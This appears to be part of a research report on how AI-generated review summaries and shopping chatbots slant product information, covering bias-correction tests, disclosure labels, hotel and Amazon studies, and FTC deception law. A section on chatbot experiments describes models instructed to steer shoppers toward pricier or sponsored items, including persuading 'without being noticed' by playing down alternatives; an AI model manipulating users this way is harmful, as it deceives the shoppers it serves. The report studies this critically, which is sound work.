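### Why the primacy scores rose

The increases in the primacy score are too large to be chance. Across 15 methods, three models and both kinds of text, the score fell in one of 90 cases, when Mirostat lowered it from 5.4% to 4.2% for Phi-3-mini's review summaries. This looks like a poor result, because the researchers had designed 11 of the methods at least partly to reduce primacy bias.

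As with Gemma, though, a higher primacy score doesn't necessarily mean worse summaries. Summarizing each third of the review separately more than doubles the score, even though it gives the beginning no extra space and produces summaries that resemble all three parts more closely than the uncorrected summaries do.

The results for the shuffled reviews also cast doubt on the score. If the researchers compared these summaries with the thirds of the original review, the opening's position can't explain why 11.5% of them still counted as biased toward it. This fits the harmless explanation that openings contain more of what a summary needs.

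With Llama-3-8B, all five prompts for summaries produced the same average similarity to the opening of a review, 0.909, compared with 0.855 without correction. One prompt is a short warning, while another tells the model to imagine how bias would distort its draft and then rewrite it, so the wording seems to have mattered very little. The difference from the uncorrected run probably comes from something else the five runs shared, perhaps longer answers.

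### The same fix on different models

On reviews, every method lowered Phi-3-mini's framing-change rate, from 34.5% to between 22.5% and 33.2%, and the larger drops are far outside the margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B's rate rose with every method, from 14.9% to between 18.9% and 26.6%. With the self-awareness prompt, the two models had similar rates, at 25.5% for Phi-3-mini and 24.0% for Llama-3.2-3B.

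*REFER* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for another prompt-based method. On one measure of bias in review summaries, it improved the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B by about three points, barely changed GPT-4o's, and made Llama-3-8B's about three points worse. A shop would have to test such a prompt on the model it uses, and test again when it changes models.

Alessa and colleagues conclude in the final abstract that the methods show the "effectiveness of targeted interventions". That conclusion is fair for Phi-3-mini on reviews but hard to defend for either Llama model. On interviews, only prompts lowered any model's framing-change rate, by 1.3 points at most.

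### Confidence labels on factual answers

In the news test, the most successful method required a model to add "high confidence" or "low confidence" to each verdict of true or false. These are the results for the 2025 news:

| Model | Strict accuracy without labels | Strict accuracy with labels | "High confidence" on true items | "High confidence" on negated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 19% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
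| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 23% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8% | 29% | 98.1% | 95.4% |

Alessa and colleagues write that this method "performed the best across all models", but it didn't help Llama-3-8B, whose strict accuracy on the older news fell from 26% to 18%. Phi-3-mini improved the most because it stopped calling nearly everything false. It accepted 53% of true items, up from 9%, but also 30% of the negated ones, up from 2%. The average hallucination rate for the three models, measured the same way as the 60% figure, would drop to 39%.

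The labels would have been little use to a reader. Llama-3-8B was wrong more than 40% of the time but labeled almost every answer high-confidence. Phi-3-mini used that label more often for news from 2025, which postdated its training, than for news from 2016 to 2020. The researchers did not report whether high-confidence answers were right more often than the others. Asking for a label seems to have changed how the models answered, without producing a usable measure of their uncertainty.

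Simply telling the models their knowledge cutoff lowered strict accuracy on the 2025 news for all three.

### Labelling a summary as AI-generated

A shop that can't make its summaries fully faithful can at least tell shoppers where the summaries come from. *Soft Deception by Design*, which found inflated summaries of hotel reviews, expresses doubt that disclosure alone would solve the problem. Angela Aerry Choi and three colleagues tested labels in a car-selling experiment. They presented their paper, *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, at a Federal Trade Commission conference on 19 March 2026.

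They randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025. One group saw no summary. The others saw either strengths and weaknesses or strengths only, with no label, a label crediting a human editor, or a label saying "AI-Generated":

| Summary | Label | Shoppers | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
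| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 |

Adding the AI label to a balanced summary led to 19% more appointments per shopper but 48% fewer purchases. Choi and colleagues call this the "AI disclosure paradox". They suggest that people think an AI has read many reviews, so the label makes the strengths and weaknesses more believable. In this explanation, shoppers go to the dealer because of the strengths but are put off by the weaknesses when they are about to spend $62,000.

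The fall in purchases from 70 to 38 has a p-value of about 0.001 by a simple test. That would normally be convincing, but seven groups and two outcomes allow 42 comparisons, and a standard correction for that many lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0012. David Holtz of Columbia Business School raised the problem of multiple comparisons when he discussed the work at the conference in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (2026). He also thought the paradox might apply only to a couple of the groups.

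The results for strengths-only summaries support his second point. For these summaries, the AI label reduced appointments, and purchases were practically the same with the label (87) as without it (85). Choi and colleagues nevertheless say the label boosted purchases for these summaries.

The strengths-only result is more relevant to slanted summaries, and it is discouraging. A reader who sees "AI-Generated" above a list of strengths does not learn which weaknesses are missing. In the balanced version, the label may have helped shoppers if it made them take real drawbacks seriously. "Backfires" refers to the platform's lost sales, and the experiment did not measure whether buyers were happier with their cars.

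Comparing the unlabelled groups also tests the pros-and-cons format with real customers. Leaving out the weaknesses raised appointments per shopper by about 10%, while the difference in purchases (85 against 70) could be due to chance. The 10% increase is far smaller than the 60% relative increase in the San Diego experiment. But the weaknesses in the published example are mild (high costs and difficult parking), and these shoppers could read the reviews and question a dealer before buying.

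### Marking the doubtful parts

A warning can also mark the specific statement that may be wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of SUVs and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, with 90 participants, the LLM tended to give the wrong cargo space for one Toyota. In the comparison that included that car, 47% of the people using the LLM chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine.

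In the second experiment, 120 people used an LLM to make three comparisons, the last designed to produce an error. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the last comparison, 26% chose correctly with plain answers, 53% with red only, and 58% with both colors. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was high in all three groups.

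The colored highlighting worked by prompting people to check the LLM's answers. Among participants in the two highlighting groups who began by asking the LLM for the full comparison, five of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. The highlighting did not significantly lower people's ratings of the tool.

Checking was unusually useful in this experiment, because Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in the difficult task. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot again may get the same error. Even with this advantage, more than four in ten participants who saw highlighting chose the wrong car.

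A more basic limitation for review summaries is that the method can't flag omissions. It can color a doubtful number, but if a summary leaves out a reviewer's complaint about a broken handle, there is no doubtful word to color. A system has to compare the summary with the review to warn about an omission.

### Links to the reviews and the order on the page

Readers could make that comparison themselves if chatbots linked each statement to its source, as some already do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

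Most people don't follow the links, though. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system in the study. Even so, satisfaction was high. A link also leads to the source of something the summary mentions, so it is a poor way to find a complaint that the summary left out.

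Aids meant to help people check AI answers can make their checking less accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares two aids for people judging AI answers against a PDF document. An explanation by an LLM made people rely on the AI more and miss errors, while the other aid, TopK, made them rely on the AI less, sometimes too little. When the answers were lists or summaries, people judged them slightly less accurately with either aid than with the PDF alone.

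Shops could also move the summary below the reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after an AI summary and after four customer reviews, in either order. The researchers edited Amazon's real summaries by hand to make positive and negative versions covering the same features.

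On a five-point scale of willingness to buy, the summary moved people's answers in its own direction by about 0.8 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

Most of that difference comes from negative summaries. Wang and colleagues estimate that a negative summary lowered willingness to buy by 1.35 points when it came first and 0.56 when it came second, while a positive one raised it by only 0.30 and 0.21. Moving the summary would therefore do little to reduce the effect of wrongly positive summaries, the kind that the San Diego researchers tested. Participants also had to go through both texts before finishing, whereas a shopper who finds the summary at the top of a page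 may never scroll down to the reviews.

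## Other studies of AI summaries and shopping

The San Diego participants answered a survey about summaries that researchers had picked because the tone had changed sharply. Shoppers on travel and retail sites see ordinary summaries, usually made from dozens of reviews, and can book or buy straight away. Several research groups have studied these summaries, mostly on hotel sites.

### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

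Joanna Quan and Wenqi Shen of Virginia Tech collected the AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities in November 2025 for *Soft Deception by Design*. They compared each summary with the hotel's customer reviews from the previous twelve months, 96,630 reviews in total. The summaries had an average sentiment score of 0.94, compared with 0.71 for the reviews. This gap of 0.23 rose to as much as 0.45 for low-quality hotels, peaking at around 2.5 to 3 stars, and shrank toward zero for hotels with a perfect rating. Hotels with few reviews also had larger gaps.

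The scores run from −1 to +1, so 0.23 is a little over a tenth of the full range. They come from VADER, a program that looks up each word in a list of positive and negative ratings, adjusts for words like "not" and "very", and adds up the results. It then squeezes the total, $x$, into the range with this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

The gap between the hotels' summary and review scores is far too consistent to be chance. It averages 1.3 times its standard deviation, so if the gaps follow a bell curve, roughly nine in ten hotels had a summary that scored higher than their reviews. Quan and Shen got the same result with a test that doesn't assume a bell curve, and again when they used only the latest six months of reviews. The pattern also held across cities and price tiers.

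None of these checks replaces VADER, and its formula could produce much of the gap by itself. Suppose four guests write enthusiastic reviews with a total of +10 each, and one writes an angry review with a total of −10. VADER scores the reviews at 0.93 and −0.93, for an average of 0.56. A summary as long as one review that keeps the four-to-one balance would have +8 of praise and −2 of complaint. Its total of +6 gives a score of 0.84, which is 0.28 above the reviews' average even though the summary has no slant.

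If all five guests were enthusiastic, the summary and the reviews would both score 0.93. The artificial gap is therefore largest for hotels with mixed reviews and disappears for hotels everyone likes, which is close to the pattern Quan and Shen found. TripAdvisor's summaries may still be too positive, but the 0.23 is poor evidence of how much. Holtz asked as a "minor question" whether the result would hold if sentiment were measured differently, but this looks like the main question. One way to answer it would be to count the praise and complaints in the reviews and check what share of each appears in the summary.

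Holtz also thought that one platform and one summarizing system could not support a general claim about AI summaries.

### Ratings after the stay

If summaries make hotels sound better than they are, guests should end up disappointed. Ctrip, a Chinese travel site, began adding AI summaries in late 2023, and some cities got them before others. Yujie Wang and five colleagues used this staggered start to study reviews from five cities. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* that average ratings fell after the summaries appeared and guests disagreed more about the same hotels, but doesn't give the size of either change.

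The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (r_1^{\text{after}} - r_1^{\text{before}}) - (r_0^{\text{after}} - r_0^{\text{before}})$$

Here $r_1$ is the average rating of hotels with the new feature, and $r_0$ is the average for hotels still waiting for it. Subtracting the change in $r_0$ removes anything that affected all the hotels, such as a bad season, but not events that affected only the cities that got the summaries first.

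In a separate randomized experiment, the same researchers found that positively slanted summaries raised people's expectations of a trip but had little effect on expectations about objective matters such as distance. This fits the idea that guests end up disappointed, because travelers can check a hotel's location on a map but can't check how noisy the room will be. But the experiment didn't measure how people felt after a stay.

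TripAdvisor's summaries seem to have had the opposite effect on ratings. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor and on Expedia, which had no such summaries. Ratings on TripAdvisor rose and became less varied. The researchers concluded that the summaries had helped travelers find hotels that suited them.

*The Effect of Review Summary*, a conference paper by the same four researchers, covers 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York during the three months before and after TripAdvisor launched the summaries in November 2023. The average rating rose by 0.056 stars, and the number of new reviews fell by 18%.

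The missing reviews could explain the entire rise. If 18 of every 100 reviews disappear, and those reviews averaged about a quarter of a star below the old average, the average of the rest goes up by 0.056 stars. The conference paper reports that strongly negative reviews accounted for most of the decline, especially at lower-status hotels. It attributes this to summaries taking away some people's reason to write, and to inexperienced reviewers imitating the summaries' positive tone. The later paper instead attributes the change to fewer bad stays and reports no sign of imitation. It is hard to tell from reviews alone whether guests had fewer bad stays or were just less likely to write about them.

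Nordqvist also describes a study of TripAdvisor in Singapore, where the number of new reviews fell by an estimated 27.5% after the summaries appeared. Highly rated reviews declined more than others, which would lower the average rating even if guests were as satisfied as before. Some of the fall in ratings on Ctrip could have the same cause, so the hotel ratings don't show whether summaries mislead guests.

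### Sales, browsing and time spent

Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, report a field experiment on Trip.com, which belongs to the same company as Ctrip. Adding AI summaries increased the share of users who made a purchase. Users also put less of their effort into detailed reviews and explored more hotels.

A good summary can increase sales by helping a traveler settle on a suitable hotel, so higher sales don't show that the summaries misled anyone. Users of Trip.com preferred summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read. Summaries that offered something beyond the human reviews were particularly good at increasing orders, so flattering descriptions don't seem to be the only reason summaries lead to bookings.

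The shift away from detailed reviews is more worrying, because reviews can correct a bad summary. In the *First Impressions* experiment with four Amazon products, Claire Wang and colleagues found that reviews and summaries had similar influence when they agreed, but when they conflicted, reviews changed people's willingness to buy about twice as much. The San Diego participants had no second text to change their minds.

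People also often misjudge what has influenced them. In about 28% of cases, Claire Wang's participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had a larger effect on their willingness to buy. They made the reverse mistake in about 5% of cases.

The car-selling experiment by Choi and colleagues measured actual sales and included a group that saw no summary. In that group, 60 of 21,153 shoppers (0.28%) bought a car, compared with 85 of 21,830 (0.39%) among shoppers who saw an unlabeled list of strengths. The purchase rate was 37% higher with the list, but with so few sales the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 1% decrease to a 91% increase. Dealer appointments rose by about 8%, which is less likely to be chance (p = 0.02), though comparing seven groups makes a chance result more likely. An unlabeled summary with both strengths and weaknesses left appointments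 almost unchanged.

In a Princeton thesis, *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce*, Zhang (2026) tested retailers' claims that AI summaries help people decide better and faster. Participants estimated product prices and made simulated purchases, with and without the summaries. The price task was based on the idea that someone who understands a product's quality should be better at guessing its price.

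The summaries improved the estimates slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. They didn't significantly reduce the time people spent on either task, and participants with a negative attitude to AI took longer with a summary. Participants with a positive attitude to AI made fewer simulated purchases with summaries than without.

This last result points the opposite way from the San Diego finding, but both could be true. A summary that reports common complaints should put some people off, and Zhang did not select summaries because they had turned positive. The result also comes from dividing participants by attitude, which makes a striking difference more likely to appear by chance. It would need repeating before anyone concluded that people who like AI buy less because of it.

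### How fake reviews can slant a summary

A summary of many reviews can be slanted even if it represents each of them accurately. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how this could happen on Amazon. Amazon's system extracts keywords that many reviews mention, rates the tone of the reviews that mention them, and uses a small language model to turn the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords don't affect the summary's tone.

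Fake reviews resemble each other more than real ones do, so they are more likely to contain the common keywords. Someone paid to praise an unfamiliar kettle will probably write that it is fast, stylish and good value, while a real customer is more likely to mention that the lid sticks after a few weeks. Fake reviews are also longer and more positive. As a result, they can have more influence on the summary than on the average star rating, which weights every review equally in Zhai and Ching's comparison.

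To test this, Zhai and Ching needed to know which products had fake reviews. They used products sold by Amazon itself as the group with few fake reviews, since earlier research had found that Amazon almost never manipulates reviews. To identify products with many, they used RateBud, a website that grades the credibility of a product's reviews. Among products on the same page of search results, those more likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries, even after the researchers controlled for category and star ratings.

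The difference disappeared among expensive products. Sellers generally refund the purchase price to people who write fake reviews, so a fake review costs much more for a $300 product than for a $20 one. This pattern makes it more likely that fake reviews caused the difference, rather than something else about Amazon's own products.

The evidence on sales is weaker. After Amazon introduced its summaries, its own products fell by about 10% in the sales rankings compared with others, while products likely to have fake reviews rose by about 20%. A 20% rise in rank, such as from 1,000th place to 800th, is not the same as 20% more sales. Other changes that helped independent sellers at around the same time could also have contributed to these shifts.

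In December 2023, TechCentral reported that some of Amazon's early summaries instead exaggerated negative feedback, which worried merchants just before the holidays.

### Chatbots that recommend products

A chatbot that gives shopping advice influences which products people see. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zac and Gal describe an experiment in which 265 people had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Participants could keep whatever they didn't spend, so choosing an expensive T-shirt left them with less money.

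One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people toward more expensive products within the budget. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the modified ChatGPT, averaging more than one euro.

Amazon's star ratings for the purchased items were about the same in all four groups, and Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, though, because most clothes that people buy have similar ratings and customers may rate a cheap shirt less strictly.

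They attribute the higher spending to the chatbots favoring well-known brands, which often charge more, while Amazon's search favors best sellers. The modified ChatGPT also used slightly warmer language. Chatbot users reported less trust than people who used search, so trust doesn't explain the result. Chatbot users also found the task harder.

In e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chatbots nearly tripled the share of people choosing sponsored books. The experiments also included chatbots with other instructions. Participants used one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

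| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

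The detection score is the average share of a participant's guesses about promoted books that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

Conversation alone made little difference. The chatbot with neutral descriptions did only 4.4 points better than search, a gap that could be due to chance. The large effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they followed it.

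Much of the chatbots' persuasion consisted of playing down the unsponsored books, either by adding caveats or by describing them flatly. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, but Salvi and colleagues didn't control which techniques a chatbot used, so this is an association. The chatbots also wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book. Playing down the alternatives resembles the omissions in the San Diego summaries, except that here the chatbots left out reasons to buy the other books.

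Participants didn't seem to regret their choices much. In each group, 30% to 39% kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were probably as good as the others on average. In the San Diego experiment, the summaries made people more likely to choose products that a customer had criticized.

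### Advice, advertising and accidental slant

An advertiser's persuasion adds up across thousands of conversations because the advertiser chooses which products to promote, whereas a summarizing model has no products to promote, and its errors partly cancel out. In the San Diego preprint, some reviews became more positive and others more negative, and most of those that changed ended up neutral.

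A slant that always runs in one direction doesn't necessarily change which product shoppers choose. If summaries made every hotel sound better by the same amount, travelers might book more rooms, but a bad hotel would gain no advantage over a good one. Quan and Shen put the boost at about 0.2 for good hotels and up to 0.4 for bad ones. If those figures are right, only the difference, up to about 0.2, would help a bad hotel take guests from a good one.

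A chatbot can also adapt to a shopper who hesitates, unlike a fixed paragraph on a product page. But deliberate persuasion is easier to stop than an accidental slant, because a company can delete an instruction to promote certain products. It has to discover an accidental slant before it can correct it, and the corrections tried in the San Diego study had mixed results.

The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Zac and Gal's experiment fall somewhere in between. The researchers hadn't told them to sell expensive clothes, yet people who used them spent more. A preference for famous brands could come from how often those brands appear in the models' training text. The slant would then be accidental, but it would still consistently favor famous brands. This experiment may be a better guide to everyday chatbot use than the ones with hidden sponsors.

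### Whether the San Diego study was the first

Jillian Fisher and colleagues published *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* in July 2025, about two months before the San Diego team reported its purchase experiment to reviewers. The San Diego researchers believed they were the first to show and measure how LLM biases affect people's decisions, which is wrong in the broad sense.

In that study, biased models swayed participants' political opinions and decisions in free conversation. People who already knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, though the correlation was weak.

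Fisher's team chose the models' political bias in advance, while the San Diego team used changes in tone that the models had made without being asked. The SUV experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues are closer to the San Diego study in this respect, because the first one used an error that the LLM tended to make on its own. That error, which was a wrong measurement rather than a change of tone, halved the share of people who picked the right car compared with ordinary search.

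In December 2024, Jia, Chi and Chi's *Unpacking the impact of AI vs. human-generated review summary* reported three experiments with 764 participants who imagined booking a hotel. Participants trusted human summaries more than AI summaries, and this trust increased their intention to book. The researchers studied the effect of a summary's source, so they didn't test whether AI summaries distorted the reviews.

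Still, the San Diego researchers may well have been the first to measure how changes in sentiment that LLMs introduced while summarizing affected product choices. Live Science comes fairly close to this narrower claim by referring to biases "introduced by" the models. According to MediaPost, the researchers describe the work as the "first quantitative study of its kind", which is too vague to dispute.

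### Why the effects differ so much in size

The experiments started from very different purchase rates, so differences in percentage points are hard to compare. Odds ratios make the comparison easier:

| Comparison | Result | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego: summary that had turned positive, against original review | 52.3% to 83.7% | 4.7 |
| Salvi and colleagues: persuasive chatbot, against search | 22.4% to 61.2% | 5.5 |
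| Salvi and colleagues: neutral chatbot, against search | 22.4% to 26.8% | 1.3 |
| Choi and colleagues: list of strengths, against no summary | 0.28% to 0.39% | 1.4 |

The two large effects come from experiments in which the researchers either picked slanted texts or told a chatbot to be persuasive. The two small effects could be due to chance.

Much of the difference probably depends on what the slanted text replaced. The San Diego summaries replaced a lukewarm or bad review, while the car platform added its list of strengths to the page. Claire Wang's experiment shows how much this can matter. When the summary came first, someone who read the positive version would score 1.65 points higher on a five-point scale of willingness to buy than someone who read the negative version, and 1.35 of those points would come from not having read the criticism. If the same is true of kettles and headlamps,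 the San Diego result mainly measures how strongly people react to criticism.

Field experiments also include people who never look at the summary, while participants in a survey experiment usually have to look at the text before they can answer. If only half of the car shoppers read the list of strengths, and it had no effect on the rest, a 37% rise in overall sales would mean that sales rose about 74% among those who read it.

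The kind of purchase also matters. Most people have no strong preference between two unfamiliar headlamps or among novels they haven't heard of, so a few sentences can decide which one they buy. A family spending $62,000 on a car has probably compared several models and will talk to a dealer before paying.

The two studies found more similar effects on how much people would spend. The San Diego participants would pay 4.5% more after reading the slanted summaries. Zac and Gal's modified chatbot raised spending by a little over one euro, or about 7% of the budget. Both effects were modest compared with the shifts in which product people chose.

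## When a slanted summary could count as deception

A shop that publishes a slanted summary can break US consumer law even if nobody there wanted the slant. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, explained what it means by deception in a letter to Congress. In this policy statement, the FTC (1983) set three conditions:

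1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it misleads are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a seller intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived, but evidence of intent can make a case easier to prove. If a seller meant an ad to convey something, the FTC presumes that it is reasonable for consumers to read it that way. It also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need the missing information.

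### A kettle with a weak lid

Suppose a kettle has 50 reviews on a shop's website. In 30, customers complain that the lid broke within months, and the other 20 are favorable. The shop's AI summary reads, "Customers love how fast this kettle boils and how good it looks on the counter." That could be true, since customers whose lids broke may still have liked the speed.

A true statement can still mislead. The FTC looks at the overall impression, and a shopper would probably take this summary to mean that most customers are satisfied. The shop might reply that "love" is an opinion, and the FTC generally avoids cases about looks and other subjective matters. But the shop is reporting what its customers think, and anyone can check that against the reviews.

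A summary can be deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, though the FTC gives no number. If 40% of shoppers read only the summary, and half of them wrongly conclude that most customers were happy, it misleads 20% of shoppers.

The San Diego experiment can't provide either of those percentages. Its participants had no other reviews to read, and the published results cover what they chose and how much they would pay, but not what they believed about other customers' experiences. A more useful test would show people the complete product page and then ask how many customers they thought were satisfied. The FTC accepts such surveys as evidence of how consumers understand a claim.

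The preprint's figure of about 4% for shifts to positive doesn't help the shop much either, because a case about the kettle would concern the people who saw that summary, however accurate the shop's other summaries were. The rate would matter more if the FTC challenged the whole summarizing system.

The experiment is most relevant to materiality. Under the FTC's standard, a claim or omission is material if people would probably have chosen differently without it, and the gap between 84% and 52% is evidence that they would. Using only summaries that had turned positive was right for this purpose, because the legal question is about that kind of summary. A shop's lawyer could still object that the purchases were hypothetical and that each participant saw a summary of one review, not of 50.

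The FTC would hardly need the experiment to establish materiality, though. It already considers information about durability, performance and quality likely to be material, and a lid that breaks within months is not durable. The study therefore gives the most support to materiality, which is the easiest condition to meet.

The FTC is more cautious about alleging deception when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products depend on repeat customers. This caution probably wouldn't protect the shop. A kettle may be cheap, but people don't buy one often, and they find out about the lid only after months of use.

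### The argument about TripAdvisor

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen apply the FTC's conditions to hotel summaries and argue that the summaries "may qualify" as deception. They cite the gap they measured between the sentiment of summaries and reviews, and survey figures showing that up to 98% of consumers read reviews before buying and 58% of US adults refer to AI summaries when they search online. They also compare the softening of complaints to dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

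The sentiment gap is relevant to whether the summaries mislead, although the scoring formula alone could produce much of it. The survey figures show that many people see reviews and AI summaries, but not what anyone concluded about a hotel, and the 58% refers to online searches in general. To bring a case against a particular summary, the FTC would need more than a reliable average gap. It would have to identify a false impression, such as that guests found the rooms quiet, and show that it was likely to affect bookings.

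Quan and Shen also argue that the summaries favor weaker sellers, because the boost they estimated is larger for bad hotels than for good ones. They connect this to the "lemons problem", which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones will pay only an average price, which drives good sellers out of the market. The argument is plausible, but Quan and Shen did not measure prices or bookings.

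Harm to better hotels fits more naturally under the FTC's power over unfair practices than under its deception test, which doesn't include such harm. The unfairness power can cover omissions that aren't deceptive. The FTC used it for home insulation, where buyers had no standard way to compare products. It required advertisers to disclose a figure for insulating ability and specified how to measure it. A similar rule for summaries might require a shop to show how many reviews were favorable and unfavorable. Quan and Shen suggest that the FTC investigate summaries across platforms, apply its deception standards to them and write transparency guidelines.

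Platforms also have a reason to avoid flattering bad sellers. Holtz cited research by Nosko and Tadelis, who argued that buyers think less of the whole marketplace when a seller turns out worse than they expected. This should matter more to TripAdvisor, which wants travelers to return, than to a shop trying to clear excess stock.

### What the shop could say in its defense

The shop's best defense is probably that the full reviews are on the same page or one click away. The FTC considers whether people can find the missing information elsewhere. In one case, it decided that the text of an ad corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter the advertised contest. But a shopper can buy a kettle without reading the reviews. The FTC has also warned that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, since reasonable consumers may only glance at the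 headline.

FTC staff reason similarly about star ratings in their answers to businesses' questions. If reviews by company insiders noticeably raise a product's average rating, the company could be breaking the law even when each review discloses the connection, because shoppers may look only at the stars. A review summary is meant to save people from reading the reviews, so a shop would have trouble arguing that they should have read them. The shop has a much stronger defense when shoppers do read the reviews. In the *First Impressions* experiment, reviews that conflicted with a summary had about twice its influence.

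The shop could also say that every summary leaves something out. The FTC agrees that an omission isn't deceptive just because consumers would have found the information useful. What matters is the impression that the rest of the text creates, so small differences in wording can be important:

| Summary of the 50 kettle reviews | What a shopper would probably conclude | Likely to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
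| "Most customers are happy with this kettle." | Most reviews are favorable | Yes, the statement is false |
| "Customers love how fast this kettle boils and how good it looks on the counter." | Most reviews are favorable | Probably |
| "What customers liked: speed and looks." | Customers liked these features, and there may be complaints | Harder to prove |
| "Customers like the speed and looks, but most say the lid broke." | The lid is a serious problem | No |

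In less obvious cases, the FTC may need evidence of what shoppers expect. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft products sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A shop could similarly argue that nobody expects a list of good points to mention the bad ones. It would be harder to make that argument about a text the shop presents as a summary of its reviews.

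The defense that no one chose the slant is weaker, because deception doesn't require intent. That defense might persuade the FTC to pursue a worse offender first. But once customers or researchers have told the shop about the slant, it can no longer say it had no reason to know.

Regulators elsewhere have rejected similar excuses for other uses of AI. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) quotes Anne Callinan, the commission's deputy chair: "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility." The commission's November guidance covers chatbot answers, product descriptions and AI-written reviews. In Britain, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent.

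### The US rule on reviews

The US has a more specific rule on reviews, but it doesn't fit slanted summaries well. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* bans fake reviews, payment for reviews with a particular sentiment, and some ways of suppressing criticism. It took effect in October 2024, and courts can impose penalties for knowing violations.

The rule, printed in full in the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), defines a consumer review as an evaluation submitted by a consumer or someone posing as one. The shop's model wrote the kettle summary, and the shop doesn't pretend otherwise, so the summary is probably not a review. The rule's ban on suppressing reviews doesn't seem to apply either. It covers businesses that hide reviews because of their rating or negative sentiment while claiming to show most or all reviews, but the 30 complaints about the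 lid are still on the page.

A summary might better fit the rule's definition of a testimonial, which is a promotional message that people are likely to take as reflecting the opinions or experiences of a consumer who has used the product. "Customers love how fast this kettle boils" comes close, although it refers to customers in general rather than to one consumer. If the summary is a testimonial, the shop could be liable for creating one that materially misrepresents customers' experiences.

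FTC staff interpret "experience" as what happened when someone used the product, not what they thought of it. On this reading, a summary that falsely reports the lids held up would be a much clearer violation than one that exaggerates how much people liked the kettle. The staff's published answers don't mention AI summaries, so it is unclear whether the FTC would treat these summaries as testimonials.

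Section 5 still applies to conduct outside the rule. The staff give the example of a site that publishes every review but puts the five-star ones on top. The rule permits this, but the site could violate Section 5 if the order makes negative reviews hard to find. A summary that omits the main complaint may have much the same effect.

### American enforcement since 2025

On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent companies warning letters about suspected violations of the review rule, each of which could bring a penalty of up to $53,088. The letter describes six kinds of banned conduct, including fake reviews and fake followers, and slanted summaries are not among them.

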